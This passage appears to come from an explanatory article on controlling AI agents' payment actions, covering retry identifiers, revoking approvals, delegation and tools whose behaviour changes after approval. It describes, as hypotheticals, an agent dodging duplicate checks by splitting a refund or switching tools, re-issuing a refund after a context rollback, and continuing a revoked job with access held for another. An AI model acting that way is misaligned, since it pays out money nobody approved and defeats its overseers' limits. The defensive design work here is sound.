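| 12:00:02 | The payment service pays and stores K7, but the network loses its reply | £40 |
| 12:00:32 | The broker stops waiting and marks the outcome as unknown | £40 |
| 12:00:33 | The broker sends the same refund with K7 again | £40 |
| 12:00:34 | The service finds K7 and returns the first refund's reference | £40 |

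The broker then moves the £40 from "reserved" to "spent". If it had created a new identifier for the second attempt, the payment service would have treated the call as a new refund, and the customer would have received £80.

Payment software has long used such identifiers, but an agent makes them less reliable. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a different plan. It might split the refund into two payments of £20 or switch to another tool. These calls look like new operations, so a service that compares only the identifier or the arguments may not recognize them as retries.

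The identifier should therefore belong to the approved operation, and software outside the model should assign it. While the outcome of K7 is unknown, the broker should refuse any other payment under the same approval. This works only if every way of paying uses the same record. The finance agent's bank has no record of K7, so the shop would have to route bank transfers through the broker too. The broker would then refuse the transfer because the £40 is already reserved.

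### Revoking work in progress

If the clerk withdraws the approval at 12:00:32, while the outcome is still unknown, the broker has to ask the payment service for the status of K7 instead of sending K7 again. The identifier prevents a second payment, but if the first request never reached the service, a retry would make the first payment without a valid approval.

What revocation can achieve depends on how far each operation has progressed:

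| State of the operation | What revocation can do |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the record | Prevent the read |
| The agent has read the record | Prevent further reads, but not erase what the agent has read |
| The broker hasn't sent the refund | Prevent the payment |
| The broker has sent the refund, with no reply | Prevent a retry, but not necessarily the payment |
| The customer has received the money or the email | Nothing by itself |

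Not every payment service can cancel a pending request, detect duplicates and report whether a request succeeded. If the shop's service couldn't report the outcome, the broker would have to keep the £40 reserved until someone checked the shop's payment records. Releasing it early could allow a second payment, while keeping it reserved indefinitely could block a legitimate one.

Restoring the agent to an earlier state doesn't help either because, as Shah and Kathrotia explain, removing steps from its context doesn't undo a request it has already sent. The agent might even issue the refund again because its context no longer contains the first attempt. They propose storing each approval's identifier and use count in a log the agent can't change, so that software can still detect the earlier use.

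Revocation is harder when more than one person has given an agent work. If the clerk and a manager have both given the finance agent jobs, withdrawing the clerk's approval shouldn't stop the manager's job. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that removes one link in the delegation but keeps a shared agent's access as long as another valid link supports it. The shop's finance agent would also have to record which approval each payment belongs to. Otherwise it could continue the clerk's refund using the access it still has for the manager's job.

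### Tools that change after approval

The limits can also fail without any change to the policy, the token or the agent. Suppose an update makes the shop's refund tool send customers' details to an outside firm. The tool keeps its name and arguments, so the clerk's approval looks the same as before. In terms of the policy-preservation condition, E(M(P)) has grown.

Zhou and Zhang propose an "effect contract" for each tool operation that lists the resources it may access, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. The broker could compare this list with the approval before every call. As with ChainCaps's manifests, errors in the list can block legitimate work or let a violation through.

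Someone also has to keep the contracts up to date. Providers can sign each version of a tool's definition, as in a proposal called ETDI, which makes changes to the definition detectable. However, a valid signature doesn't prove that the program behind the definition still behaves the same way. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing the code, the developer's specifications and the network traffic of different versions, then having someone review any new recipient or effect.

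The shop could do this for a tool that runs on its own computers. With a remote payment service, the shop can observe only what it sends and what comes back, so it may never find out where the service forwards the data. It can still limit what a changed tool could disclose by sending only the order number and the amount.
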